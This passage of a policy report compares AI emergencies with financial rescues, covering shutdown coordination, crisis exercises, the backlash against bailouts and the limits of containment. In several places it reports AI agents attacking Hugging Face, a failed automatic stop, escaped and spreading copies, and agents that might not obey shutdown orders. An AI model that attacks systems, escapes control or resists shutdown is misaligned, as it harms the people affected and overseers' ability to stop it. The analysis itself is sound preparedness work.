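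Chatham House's other proposals would help sooner. It wants emergency lines between leaders, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and it wants companies to plan joint shutdowns with governments. It also proposes cross-border teams of technical experts from allied countries' AI safety institutes. These teams would probably leave out China, which makes the emergency lines between leaders more important.

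The 2008 response suggests that governments should prepare a short joint statement like the G7's in advance and name people who can approve it at any hour. Each government would also need the legal power to carry out its part. Congress has not yet created a power to order shutdowns, so the United States might be unable to keep a joint promise to stop a dangerous model.

#### Why a joint stop is harder than a joint rate cut

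A central bank that cut rates on 8 October would have helped its own economy even if no other bank had joined it, but a country that stops its AI companies alone loses ground to its rivals, just as a company does when it pauses alone.

Suppose two rival countries are training dangerous AI systems. Stopping costs a country $2 billion. If only one stops, it loses a further $5 billion to the other, which gains that amount. Unless both stop, each also suffers $10 billion of damage. If a country expects its rival to stop, it loses $2 billion by stopping and $5 billion by carrying on (the $10 billion of damage minus the $5 billion gain), so it stops. If it expects its rival to carry on, it loses $17 billion by stopping and $10 billion by carrying on, so it carries on. Each country therefore does what it expects the other to do, as depositors do in a bank run.

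A joint stop therefore requires both governments to take the danger seriously. In this example, a government that expects less than $7 billion of damage will carry on even if it is sure its rival will stop. Condon reports that Trump considers fears about AI overblown.

Each government also has to trust the other to stop. Anyone could check on 8 October whether a central bank had cut its rate, but a training run inside a private data centre is much harder to see. Wilkinson and colleagues say China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods, while the United States sees no reason to restrain its AI industry through international agreements.

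Rivalry between governments matters less when they are trying to contain one system that has escaped its owner's control. The owner usually gains nothing from leaving it running, and other governments can cut it off from computers on their own territory without slowing their own research. Cooperation would be much harder if one government were using the system deliberately, or suspected that its rival had invented the emergency to make it stop its research.

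## Crisis exercises and what they revealed

Governments can test how well they would cooperate in an emergency by rehearsing one, as financial authorities have done for more than 20 years. A British exercise in 2004 exposed a gap in the law on failing banks, but the gap was still there when Northern Rock, a large mortgage lender, suffered a run in September 2007.

### How a financial exercise works

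Between 2008 and 2020 the World Bank ran 39 exercises for financial authorities in 27 countries. According to *The World Bank Crisis Simulation Exercise Handbook* (Lee, 2023), a control team of organisers writes a story about, for example, a bank in trouble. Officials from the central bank, the finance ministry and other authorities form player teams. The control team sends them private emails and public news in stages, so a supervisor may know about a loss that the ministry has not heard of. The players decide what to share with whom, and act under their own country's laws. The control team plays everybody else in the story and adapts its messages to what the players do.

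Somebody also has to record the decisions. The Financial Stability Institute's *Cross-border crisis simulation exercise in sub-Saharan Africa* (2023) describes a 2023 exercise for eight African countries in which each authority had an observer at all its internal meetings. The organisers drew on the observers' notes for their published recommendations.

Two common, simpler formats are the tabletop exercise, in which players discuss what they would do as the story unfolds, and the drill, in which they carry out steps they already know. Silicon Valley Bank might have discovered through a drill that it could not move its collateral to the Fed in an afternoon.

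Lee advises organisers never to call an exercise a test. Players who think they are being graded give textbook answers, or put off decisions and ask for more information. Officials in one country used an exercise to check their new binder of crisis instructions, and comparing every message with it slowed everything down. They realised that no binder could cover every case. The advice is sensible, but without grading, it is easy for nobody to take responsibility for the weaknesses an exercise reveals.

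### Britain's warning before Northern Rock

From 2004 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which then regulated banks, rehearsed crises together. One of the first exercises concerned a major institution that was short of cash. According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), the officials' report on the exercise noted that they had hardly worked out how to deal with an important firm that was insolvent, or who would do it. They found this gap, the most important one, by noticing that the scenario had left out insolvency.

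In 2005 the three authorities concluded that their legal options for a failing bank, bailing it out or letting it collapse and dealing with the consequences, would not be enough in a crisis. In their big exercise that November, more than 1,000 people from the authorities and some 80 organisations instead rehearsed widespread disruption in London and other financial centres, Mondo Visione reported.

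The Treasury did not treat the legal gap as a priority because the economy was doing well and other crisis planning seemed more pressing. Its financial stability team had only 17 officials. After two more exercises, in December 2006 and March 2007, the authorities decided to develop a special procedure for failing banks, and in May they agreed to write a consultation document. They published a first discussion paper in October, a month after the run.

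Northern Rock's customers withdrew £4.6 billion in a few days. Ordinary insolvency law would have locked depositors out of their savings for months, so the Treasury guaranteed the deposits. It nationalised the bank the following February, under a law that Parliament had passed the day before. As with the American Break the Glass memo, British officials had identified the problem but had not drafted a bill. Edward Leigh, who chaired the parliamentary committee that reviewed the case, said the weakness was evident in 2004 "but nothing much was done" (UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock*, 2009).

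The Treasury did much better with Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage lender, in September 2008. Regulators ruled on a Saturday that it could no longer take deposits, and by Monday another bank had bought its deposits and branches. The National Audit Office credits both the experience of Northern Rock and the new law. The law probably mattered more, because without it even an experienced team would have had the same two bad options. Parliament made the powers permanent in 2009, and the Bank of England used them in March 2023 to sell Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary to HSBC over a weekend.

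Northern Rock closed accounts by hand, and it estimated that repaying all its depositors would take 10 to 12 weeks, with mistakes in a quarter of cases. An exercise with an imaginary bank would not have revealed these problems.

### Later financial exercises

In October 2014 the US treasury secretary and the heads of the Fed, the FDIC and the Bank of England met in Washington to rehearse the decisions they would have to make if a global bank failed. They practised communication and planning, according to City A.M.'s *Carney flies to Washington for bank war-game*. The two governments said the discussion had improved their understanding of each other's plans for winding up such a bank. Those plans are still untried. When Credit Suisse failed in 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a sale to UBS instead of using the plan that regulators had prepared for it.

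The Nordic and Baltic countries share several large banks. In January 2019, 31 of their authorities spent two days simulating a crisis at fictitious banks and promised to study the results, according to the Government of Sweden's *Statement regarding Nordic Baltic financial crisis simulation January 2019* (2019). They held a bigger exercise in September 2024, with nearly 450 participants, which a team of 70 had spent 17 months preparing. The chair of the Nordic-Baltic Stability Group called it "highly intense and successful" in Norges Bank's *Report on the Nordic-Baltic Stability Group financial crisis simulation exercise* (2025).

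The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, was more candid about its African exercise. The players had to deal with the collapse of "Cape Bank", an invented South African group with an important subsidiary in each of the other seven countries. They shared information willingly, but often told one another about decisions only after taking them. When an investor offered to buy the whole group, four of the eight countries still chose a national solution. About half the authorities issued press statements, at different times and with different messages. European governments had behaved much the same way in early October 2008, which suggests that players can behave realistically even when no real money is at stake.

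British authorities and financial firms also rehearse technical failures. In the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024), they rehearsed an infrastructure failure so severe that the whole financial sector had to shut down and restart. Of these exercises, it comes closest to rehearsing an order to shut down a service that everybody depends on. A separate test that year, simulating a suspected cyberattack, found that firms had mature response plans but did not fully understand how their own disruption could threaten the wider system, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*.

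The most recent exercises extend across borders and beyond banks. In November 2025, 38 clearing houses around the world, which stand between buyers and sellers and bear the loss if one defaults, simultaneously practised handling the default of the same fictional member. In findings published in June 2026, the Bank of England identified parts of the clearing houses' procedures that need work (Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publish key observations and findings*, 2026). The Bank is also testing how private markets would handle a severe global shock, in an exercise with more than 40 firms. The 17 asset managers among them are taking part voluntarily because the Bank does not regulate them, the Miami Herald reports. A government that wanted AI developers to join an exercise might also have to rely on voluntary participation.

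### Whether rehearsing helps

It is hard to show that exercises improve real responses. Crises are rare, nobody can see how the same crisis would have gone without the exercise, and authorities that rehearse may be better prepared in other ways. The British case shows that an exercise can find a serious gap three years before a crisis, and that authorities may still not fix it.

Evidence on follow-up is mixed. After a British exercise on a major cyber incident in November 2018, the Bank of England said firms and authorities had carried out the recommendations of the previous exercise, according to Markets Media's *Bank of England Sector Resilience Exercise* (2019). This is the organiser's own assessment, but the success has a plausible explanation. A permanent group of authorities and firms, set up in 2015, both runs the exercises and maintains the sector's response plan, so any work it leaves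 unfinished comes up again at the next exercise. Emergency services in the far north of Europe also hold a joint rescue exercise every two years, but the lessons of 2019 largely repeated those of 2013, 2015 and 2017, according to the Barents Euro-Arctic Council's *Barents Rescue 2019 info page*. A permanent programme is therefore not enough by itself, and each finding also needs a named owner and a deadline.

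Another objection is that organisers choose scenarios they know how to handle. Denmark's financial authorities wrote the scenario for a recent exercise with the 11 large financial organisations that took part (GRC Report's *Danish Cyber Stress Test Spurs New Financial Sector Resilience Measures*). Firms know best where their systems are weak, but they also have a reason to steer the scenario away from those weaknesses. British regulators reduce this problem by mounting real attacks on banks' live systems. In 2025 these attacks still revealed gaps in basic defences, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*.

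An exercise introduces participants to one another even if its scenario is badly chosen. In the African exercise, authorities that already had contacts communicated noticeably better. Those contacts should also help in a crisis nobody foresaw, whereas a detailed plan for a different crisis may not.

### Rehearsals for AI emergencies

The US government held its first exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran it with companies including OpenAI and Nvidia and kept the scenario secret, as it normally does (Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). Participants looked for weaknesses in their response plans and in how they shared information. SecurityWeek reported that CISA planned to turn the lessons into a playbook and test it in a second exercise.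 CISA has since held a second exercise, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Planning a second exercise is sound practice because it gives the agency a reason to finish the work from the first.

Think tanks have tried more extreme scenarios.

- The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a workshop in Washington where players had little time and only ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control.
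- RAND, a US research organisation, ran a series of exercises set on the "day after" a crisis. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on one about AI and biological threats, and propose better disease surveillance, closer monitoring of how dangerous AI spreads, and more counterintelligence.
- Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

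In July 2026 members of the US Congress also played a war game about Taiwan in which they had to respond to AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, according to *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI company executives were rehearsing too, but for the political aftermath of a catastrophe. The catastrophe they have in mind is most likely a cyberattack that knocks out services such as banking or the internet, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt* (2026).

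Most of these exercises are discussions among people who would give orders or advice in a crisis. They can show a minister that nobody knows whom to call, but not whether a model will stop when ordered to. OpenAI expected its automatic stop to work, but it failed in September 2026, and only a drill on the real system would have revealed the fault beforehand.

### Planning by capability instead of by scenario

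An exercise tests one scenario at a time, and the real emergency will probably be different. Mengesha and colleagues point out that pandemic flu topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet its planners did not allow for a disease that could spread through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. They propose asking instead which abilities a government would need across many different futures.

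They first build a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each class they choose three binary features, which gives eight combinations, and look for a scenario to fit each. For loss of control, the features are whether the AI's abilities are concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has begun to improve itself. Choosing the features first makes it harder to fill the library with familiar dangers. US emergency planners once used 15 scenarios for a similar purpose, and 12 of them involved terrorism.

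A capability in this scheme is an action applied to a target, such as cutting off a model that is in use. Raters ask five questions about each capability in each scenario:

1. Does the scenario create a need for it?
2. Could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation?
3. Would the response fail without it?
4. How much would it change the outcome?
5. How much harm would it do to others?

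The first three answers are yes or no, and the last two are on a three-point scale. A government can then, for example, pick out every capability that helps in many scenarios and rarely does much harm.

The full table has about 1,800 cells, covering 65 capabilities and nearly 30 scenarios, but the pilot covered only 13 capabilities. The gap between what the government needed and what it could improvise was 62% in loss-of-control scenarios, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. Hospitals, police and cybersecurity agencies already do part of what the last two require.

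Responding to some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a government that had prepared most of them could still fail. Even if each had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only 28% of the time (0.9¹²).

These numbers are fragile because no capability had more than two ratings per scenario. When several scenarios fitted a combination, the team chose the more severe. Raters also assumed that the capabilities needed earlier in a response were missing, which may make the later ones look harder to use.

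In the team's ranking of capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most ways of setting priorities. But when the team counted only actions that would change the course of the crisis without severe side effects, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model. Coordination nearly always helps, but it is seldom enough on its own. The team recommends naming a lead institution for each type of crisis now, which costs little and would answer the question British officials left open in 2004.

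### China's four phases

Mengesha and colleagues note that Britain's risk register treats AI as a chronic problem instead of a possible sudden emergency. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 goes further on paper, listing AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as something to monitor and prevent (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

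Chinese law divides any emergency into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. They also recommend that companies review their response afterwards, though Britain's experience after 2004 suggests that a review achieves little unless somebody acts on it promptly.

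The framework gives everyone the same sequence of phases and scale of severity, which the American arrangements lack. It doesn't establish whether anybody can do what each phase requires, which is what Mengesha and colleagues ask. Zhang and colleagues add that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped. They want developers to commit in advance to testing for dangerous abilities and to adding safeguards when a model reaches set thresholds. In their analogy, they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes, so their proposal would help little once a model was out of control.

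## The political backlash

The 2008 financial crisis is a precedent for AI executives who rehearse for public anger after a catastrophe. The bank rescue cost the US government far less than people expected, but it was deeply unpopular, and Congress responded to the anger by taking away some of the powers that had stopped the panic.

### The House votes no

On 29 September 2008 the House of Representatives rejected the TARP bill by 228 votes to 205, although President Bush and the leaders of both parties had asked members to pass it. More than two-thirds of Republicans and 40% of Democrats voted against it (PBS News Hour, *House Rejects $700 Billion Bailout; Stocks Plummet*, 2008). Elections were five weeks away (MPR News, *House rejects bailout plan*, 2008). Members of both parties most often gave public opposition as their reason for voting no (Los Angeles Times, *House rejects historic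 rescue as markets take a record dive*).

Share prices were already falling during the vote. As the noes pulled ahead, a Democratic leader walked around the chamber repeating, "The market is falling." The Dow Jones index lost 777.68 points, or nearly 7%, its biggest closing drop in points up to then (KPBS (2008)). Two days later the Senate passed a revised bill with added tax breaks and a higher limit on deposit insurance, and on 3 October the House passed it by 263 votes to 171. The market's fall and the additions to the bill probably both changed some minds, but it is unclear which mattered more.

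### Bonuses, the Tea Party and Occupy

In March 2009 the public learned that AIG was paying about $165 million in bonuses to staff of the unit that had sold credit protection. The government owned nearly 80% of the company by then and had committed more than $170 billion to it, so the bonuses came to about 0.1% of the rescue. AIG said contracts signed a year earlier obliged it to pay, and it needed these employees to wind down trades few others understood. The House voted 328 to 93 to tax such bonuses at 90%, but the Senate never passed the bill.

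The Tea Party movement had begun a few weeks earlier in response to a different rescue, a plan to help people who could not pay their mortgages. On 19 February 2009 Rick Santelli, a commentator on the business channel CNBC, said on air that the plan rewarded bad behaviour, and he called for a "tea party" in Chicago. Protests under that name spread across the country, and activists turned on Republicans who had supported TARP. One of them, Senator Bob Bennett of Utah, lost his party's nomination in May 2010. That November the Republicans gained 63 seats in the House, though high unemployment and a disputed health care law also hurt the Democrats.

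Protesters on the left took longer to organise. In September 2011 Occupy Wall Street set up camp in a park in New York's financial district and stayed for two months. The protesters chanted that banks got bailed out while "we got sold out", and said they spoke for the 99% of Americans who were not rich.

### A small bill and lasting anger

The Congressional Budget Office (2024), which estimates costs for Congress, put TARP's final net cost at $31 billion, or about $100 per American. The total below includes a small programme for community lenders.

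| Recipient | Paid out | Final result for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Banks, through the main capital programme | $205 billion | Gain of $16 billion |
| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | $40 billion | Gain of $8 billion |
| AIG | $68 billion | Cost of $15 billion |
| Car industry | $80 billion | Cost of $12 billion |
| Programmes to revive credit markets | $19 billion | Gain of $3 billion |
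| Homeowners at risk of foreclosure | $31 billion | Cost of $31 billion |
| Total | $444 billion | Cost of $31 billion |

Even this overstates the cost of rescuing AIG. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2023) notes that the Treasury also received AIG shares outside TARP and sold them for $17.5 billion, which more than covered the loss.

By these figures, the banks repaid the government at a profit to it and homeowners received the largest subsidy, but many voters felt the opposite had happened. Timing partly explains this. The official estimate of TARP's cost peaked at $356 billion in April 2009, according to CRFB's *CBO's Latest Estimate of TARP*, just after the AIG bonuses became public. By November 2010 the estimate had fallen to $25 billion, but the Los Angeles Times' *TARP program to cost U.S. taxpayers $25 billion, CBO says* (2010) still called the programme "widely reviled".

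The accounts also leave out what the help was worth to its recipients. In September 2008 the investor Warren Buffett charged Goldman Sachs a 10% annual dividend for capital. Three weeks later the Treasury charged Goldman and eight other large banks 5%. Goldman took $10 billion from the Treasury, so the lower rate saved it $500 million a year, even though the government made money on the deal.

TARP paid financial institutions ten times as much as it spent on preventing foreclosures. According to *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), the mortgage programmes helped more than 3.3 million homeowners, but about 10 million Americans lost their homes in the crisis.

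Few people at the top were punished for the 2008 financial crisis, and that grievance still has political force 18 years later. In a resolution on AI bailouts, Representative Greg Casar (2026) complains that almost nobody who issued or sold fraudulent securities faced legal consequences.

The complaint about homeowners fits Occupy better than the Tea Party, which began as a protest against helping them. But both movements thought the government had rescued people from the results of their own recklessness, and repayment did not address that objection.

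### Did justice have to wait?

Ten years after the crisis, Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson wrote in Gulf News' *Don't let the memories of 2008 fade away* that their actions often seemed unjust even to them, because those actions helped some of the people and firms that had caused the damage. They argued that the policies needed to stop a panic are always unpopular, and that delaying them makes the economic damage worse. They also claimed a "substantial profit to the taxpayer", which is true of the bank investments but not of TARP as a whole.

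Boston Review answers that the unfairness was a choice. It points out that Paulson's plan did not remove bank leaders, limit bonuses, penalise firms or give them any public duties, though Congress did put some limits on executives' pay into the law. When Franklin Roosevelt stopped a banking panic in 1933, he also condemned the financiers he blamed for it, and his administration prosecuted some of them.

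The rescuers have the better argument about October 2008, when they needed nine banks to sign within a day and harsh terms might have driven the healthy ones away. But that argument does not apply to the years after the panic, when investigating bankers would not have caused a run. Reckless lending is often legal, so prosecutors could not have satisfied everyone. The government could still have spent more on homeowners. Foreclosures took months, so officials had time to design better help.

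### Elections after financial crises

Voters in other countries have also turned against their governments after financial crises. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 elections and 103 financial crises in 20 advanced democracies between 1870 and 2014, though its figures for extreme parties start in 1919. On average, far-right parties won about 6% of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after. Controlling for economic growth and inflation reduces the estimated increase to about 30%, which would turn 6% into roughly 8%. Far-left parties made no comparable gain.

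A deep recession alone does not seem to produce this effect. The economists found much smaller political changes after recessions in which output fell even further than in financial crises but the banks did not fail. The far right's gains also remain when the economists leave out the 1930s and the years after 2008.

*The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015), a summary of the research, also reports that anti-government demonstrations almost tripled after crises and that governments' majorities shrank. Most of the effects faded within a decade. It suggests that voters may see a financial crisis as an "inexcusable" result of policy failures and favouritism, but an oil shock or a war as excusable. It also mentions bitter disputes between creditors and debtors, and the unpopularity of bailouts. The study does not test these explanations against each other,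 so it cannot show how much of the anger came from the rescue and how much from the crash. It also counts votes by party, so it would miss a movement like the Tea Party, which worked inside an existing party.

### What Congress took away

Congress restricted three of the main tools used in 2008: Section 13(3) lending, FDIC guarantees of bank debt, and the use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, for example, bars the Fed from lending to insolvent borrowers or designing a loan for a single company. Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson regret the restrictions because these powers were critical in stopping the panic, though they welcome Dodd-Frank's new procedure for winding down a failing financial firm. The ban on single-company loans was a reasonable response to the AIG rescue. Making the FDIC wait for a vote in Congress during a panic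 is riskier, because members would face the same pressure from voters as they did on 29 September 2008.

### Why 2020 was milder

The Senate passed the main US pandemic relief law in March 2020 by 96 votes to none, although it cost about $2 trillion and included money to support the Fed's emergency lending. No movement comparable to the Tea Party formed against it. The distinction Funke and colleagues draw offers one explanation, because hardly anyone blamed banks or airlines for the virus. The law also sent most Americans payments of up to $1,200, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and supported small businesses, so people could see that large companies were not the only ones getting help.

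These two explanations are hard to separate, because the crisis was excusable and the government's response was also more generous. But people did protest against stay-at-home orders in 2020. In April, demonstrators, some of them armed, entered Michigan's state capitol. They were angry about the governor's restrictions rather than about whom officials had rescued.

### Whom would people blame in an AI emergency?

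An AI emergency could provoke both kinds of anger. If a developer's agents caused the harm, voters would probably see the harm as inexcusable, and the government might still have to work with the developer to stop it. The company might get public money, government computers or protection from lawsuits while its victims waited for compensation. It might also pay large sums to keep the engineers who understood the system, for the same reason AIG gave for its bonuses.

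AI companies would enter such an emergency with little public goodwill. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In October, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

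Polls suggest that the public favours firm action. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

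But these questions are about AI in general, and a shutdown order would take away a particular service that people use. In the ABC News poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. Some people who support slower AI development may still be angry when their employer's software stops working. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they benefited from AI, so a shutdown could quickly become a partisan dispute. Few Americans think either party handles AI better, according to Ortutay and Sanders, so neither party could count on much trust at the start.

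Officials who acted in time would also have trouble proving that they had prevented a disaster. In 2008 people could see the bailouts but not the depression that the rescuers believed they had prevented. In an AI emergency, customers would see a service go down but not the attack that the shutdown prevented. A quick public account of the evidence would help, as would restoring service to hospitals and other essential users first. Without these steps, Congress might respond to an unpopular shutdown by abolishing the power to order one, much as it restricted emergency lending after 2008.

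### Ruling out AI bailouts

Politicians are already arguing about AI bailouts, but mostly about bailouts after a market crash. Such a crash would begin when investors stopped expecting AI companies to earn enough to justify their spending, which could happen even if the systems worked perfectly. Ramzanali, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, estimates that a fall like the one after the dot-com boom could destroy more than $20 trillion of American households' wealth. He distinguishes this kind of crash from other AI crises, such as a national security incident.

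Casar and another House Democrat, Maxine Waters, announced their resolution against AI bailouts on 28 October 2026. It is nonbinding (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). The resolution opposes rescuing insolvent AI firms, or financial firms exposed to them, through Section 13(3), the Exchange Stabilization Fund, public capital or debt guarantees. It says such firms should go through ordinary bankruptcy or the existing procedures for failed financial firms. Executives who broke the law or took excessive risks would have to give up their gains, including any yachts and survival bunkers.

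The position has some appeal on the right. In *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, published on a conservative website, Bolt (2026) urged Republicans to adopt it. People are also starting to use the word "bailout" for policies that don't rescue anyone from bankruptcy. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) apply it to a bill that they say is full of favours for the AI industry.

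Ramzanali also opposes a bailout, but says that if the government helps firms, the public should get something in return, such as shares. That would probably be popular. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc 2026) reports a survey in which 69% supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. Yet public ownership of most of AIG did not prevent the outcry over its bonuses, because voters also cared about how the company treated the people they blamed.

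Refusing to bail out investors could cause trouble if a market crash turned into an AI emergency. Suppose a large AI provider ran out of money and was about to switch off a model that hospitals used. Casar's resolution opposes special assistance to keep an insolvent AI firm operating, so it seems to oppose even a loan to keep the service running for a week. Bankruptcy courts can let a failed company keep operating, but somebody has to pay for its electricity and staff. Congress could allow the government to buy the service for essential users while the shareholders took their losses.

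An AI emergency could also cause a market crash. According to the resolution, ten or fewer AI-related firms are worth more than $27 trillion, over 80% of a year's US output. Officials might therefore hesitate to order a company to shut down its main model, because doing so might hurt many people's retirement savings. The company might also demand compensation, which voters could see as another bailout. Congress could settle this beforehand by allowing compensation only if an independent review found the company had not been at fault.

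## What money could do that nothing can do for AI

In a financial panic, banks run short of cash, and a central bank can create more. No authority can create an equivalent remedy for an AI emergency. Compensation might settle a company's claim after a shutdown, but no payment will end a cyberattack or bring back a stolen model. This is the most serious objection to using financial rescues as a template. It combines several differences between money and containment, some much more important than others.

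### No unlimited supply of containment

The European Central Bank could promise unlimited bond purchases in 2012 because it creates euros. Euros are also interchangeable, so a central bank that lends a bank too little on Monday can lend it more on Tuesday. Responders who want to contain an AI system that has spread, however, must stop every copy. If copies run on 1,000 machines and each shutdown attempt independently works 99% of the time, the chance of stopping them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. On average ten copies would survive, and if they doubled every day, there would be more than 1,000 again within a week.

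This bad case is not likely, because responders could try again and the largest models run only on expensive hardware. But the last resorts researchers have considered are far cruder than a loan. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. Any of them might fail, and the first two would do enormous damage even if they worked.

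Defenders lack a complete remedy even for lesser threats. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for dangers to the EU's financial system. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) concludes that no fully effective framework exists for reducing the cyber risk that advanced AI poses to finance.

Money has limits too, but when the New York Fed ran short of gold in 1933 and Ireland ran short of euros after 2008, somebody else could supply what was missing. If the developer, the cloud companies and the government all fail to contain an AI system, they have no more capable institution to turn to.

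### Whether a promise can influence an AI system

An official statement can end a run but has no effect on a copied file. A pathogen designed with an AI model's help would also keep spreading, although a warning could slow it by persuading people to stay home.

AI agents are a harder case because they respond to information. Danielsson argues that the usual rewards and punishments fail on AI, since "it does not fear jail or losing a bonus." But he expects banks' AI systems to respond to promises. If they know that a central bank will step in once prices fall by a set amount, he reasons, they will not choose strategies that profit only if prices fall further.

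These views are compatible. A system built to make profits reacts to whatever changes its profits, and a central bank can change them by moving prices, but a threat of jail has no bearing on that goal. So a promise can influence an AI system only if officials know what the system is trying to achieve and can affect whether it succeeds. Officials may know what a bank's trading system is trying to achieve, but they are much less likely to know this about an escaped agent. Outside investigators needed several visits to OpenAI to work out why its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

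### Published weights cannot be recalled

A central bank can close an emergency lending programme once borrowers repay, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot get them back. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek lead in them, and OpenAI and Google have also released some. Danielsson estimates that open-weight models are months rather than years behind the best private ones.

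A few months can make a large difference. The ESRB cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average, but by the following spring the newest models could complete all of it. If open-weight models are nine months behind, a company that restricts access to such a model gives defenders about nine months to repair their systems before anyone can run something similar. Emergency lending also gives time to fix an underlying weakness, and in both cases the time is wasted if nobody does.

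Open-weight models can also help in an emergency. Hugging Face's analysts turned to a model they ran themselves after commercial models refused to help study the attack. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model does not lose it when a provider fails. A government that banned open weights would make one kind of emergency less likely but would have fewer substitutes when commercial models were unavailable.

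Officials can lift a shutdown order that turns out to be unnecessary, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it removed its controls on Anthropic's models, but nobody can reverse a decision to publish. Mistakes about publication are therefore usually worse than mistakes about shutdowns, although a shutdown can also cause irreversible harm, for example if a patient dies because a hospital loses its software.

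### A counterpart to collateral

Bagehot's test of the collateral has no obvious counterpart in AI, and officials have no agreed way to judge whether a model is safe. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers publish quite different thresholds for dangerous abilities, and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic's policy now makes any slowdown conditional on its rivals taking measures it can verify, so the lack of a test also gives companies a reason not to slow down.

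*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) proposes that AI developers put their own money at stake by forming a mutual insurer, which they would own. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool spending on safety research. Each developer would then have a financial reason to notice a rival's carelessness. But an insurance fund only compensates people after the harm, whereas collateral protects a central bank in full if the borrower fails. The fund also wouldn't help an official who has to decide within hours whether to let a model keep running.

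A cruder test might work. Officials could ask whether a developer can prove within an hour that it has stopped a model and can account for every copy of the weights. Like Bagehot's test, this relies on something outsiders can check and leaves the harder question of soundness for later. OpenAI would have failed it on 20 September 2026, when stopping one training run took two and a half hours. The test is an inference from Bagehot's rule, and it could miss a stolen copy that the developer doesn't know about.

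### Remedies that help the attacker

Unlike depositors in a bank run, an attacker with a capable AI model can study the defenders' response and use it against them. A patch that repairs a software flaw also shows attackers where the flaw was. The ESRB reports that advanced models can now turn that information into a working attack in much less than a day. Attackers used to need weeks, which gave banks time to test a patch before installing it. Now a bank stays exposed while it tests carefully, but may break its own systems if it rushes.

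AI may have to carry out an order to stop a program. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) considers data centres in which AI agents operate the software that assigns work to machines. If officials order the operator of such a data centre to end a program, they need to verify that the agents obey. Financial firms also adapt to rescues, for instance by taking more risk, but usually over years, and they cannot stop the central bank from sending the money.

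### Chips and cloud services as control points

Every AI system runs on chips, and governments may be able to control those. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* summarises Sastry and colleagues' 2024 argument for governing AI through compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count the chips inside, and suppliers can refuse customers. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can also record what customers do and enforce rules on them. If an escaped agent had rented servers from a cloud company, the company could close the account without understanding how the agent worked.

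This is the closest AI comes to a central bank's control over money. But a central bank calms a panic by adding cash, while a government would contain an AI system by taking away computing power, possibly including that of other customers who did nothing wrong. According to the ESRB, the US export controls of June 2026 had such a side effect when they effectively halted a programme in which Anthropic let selected organisations use its model to find and repair flaws in critical software.

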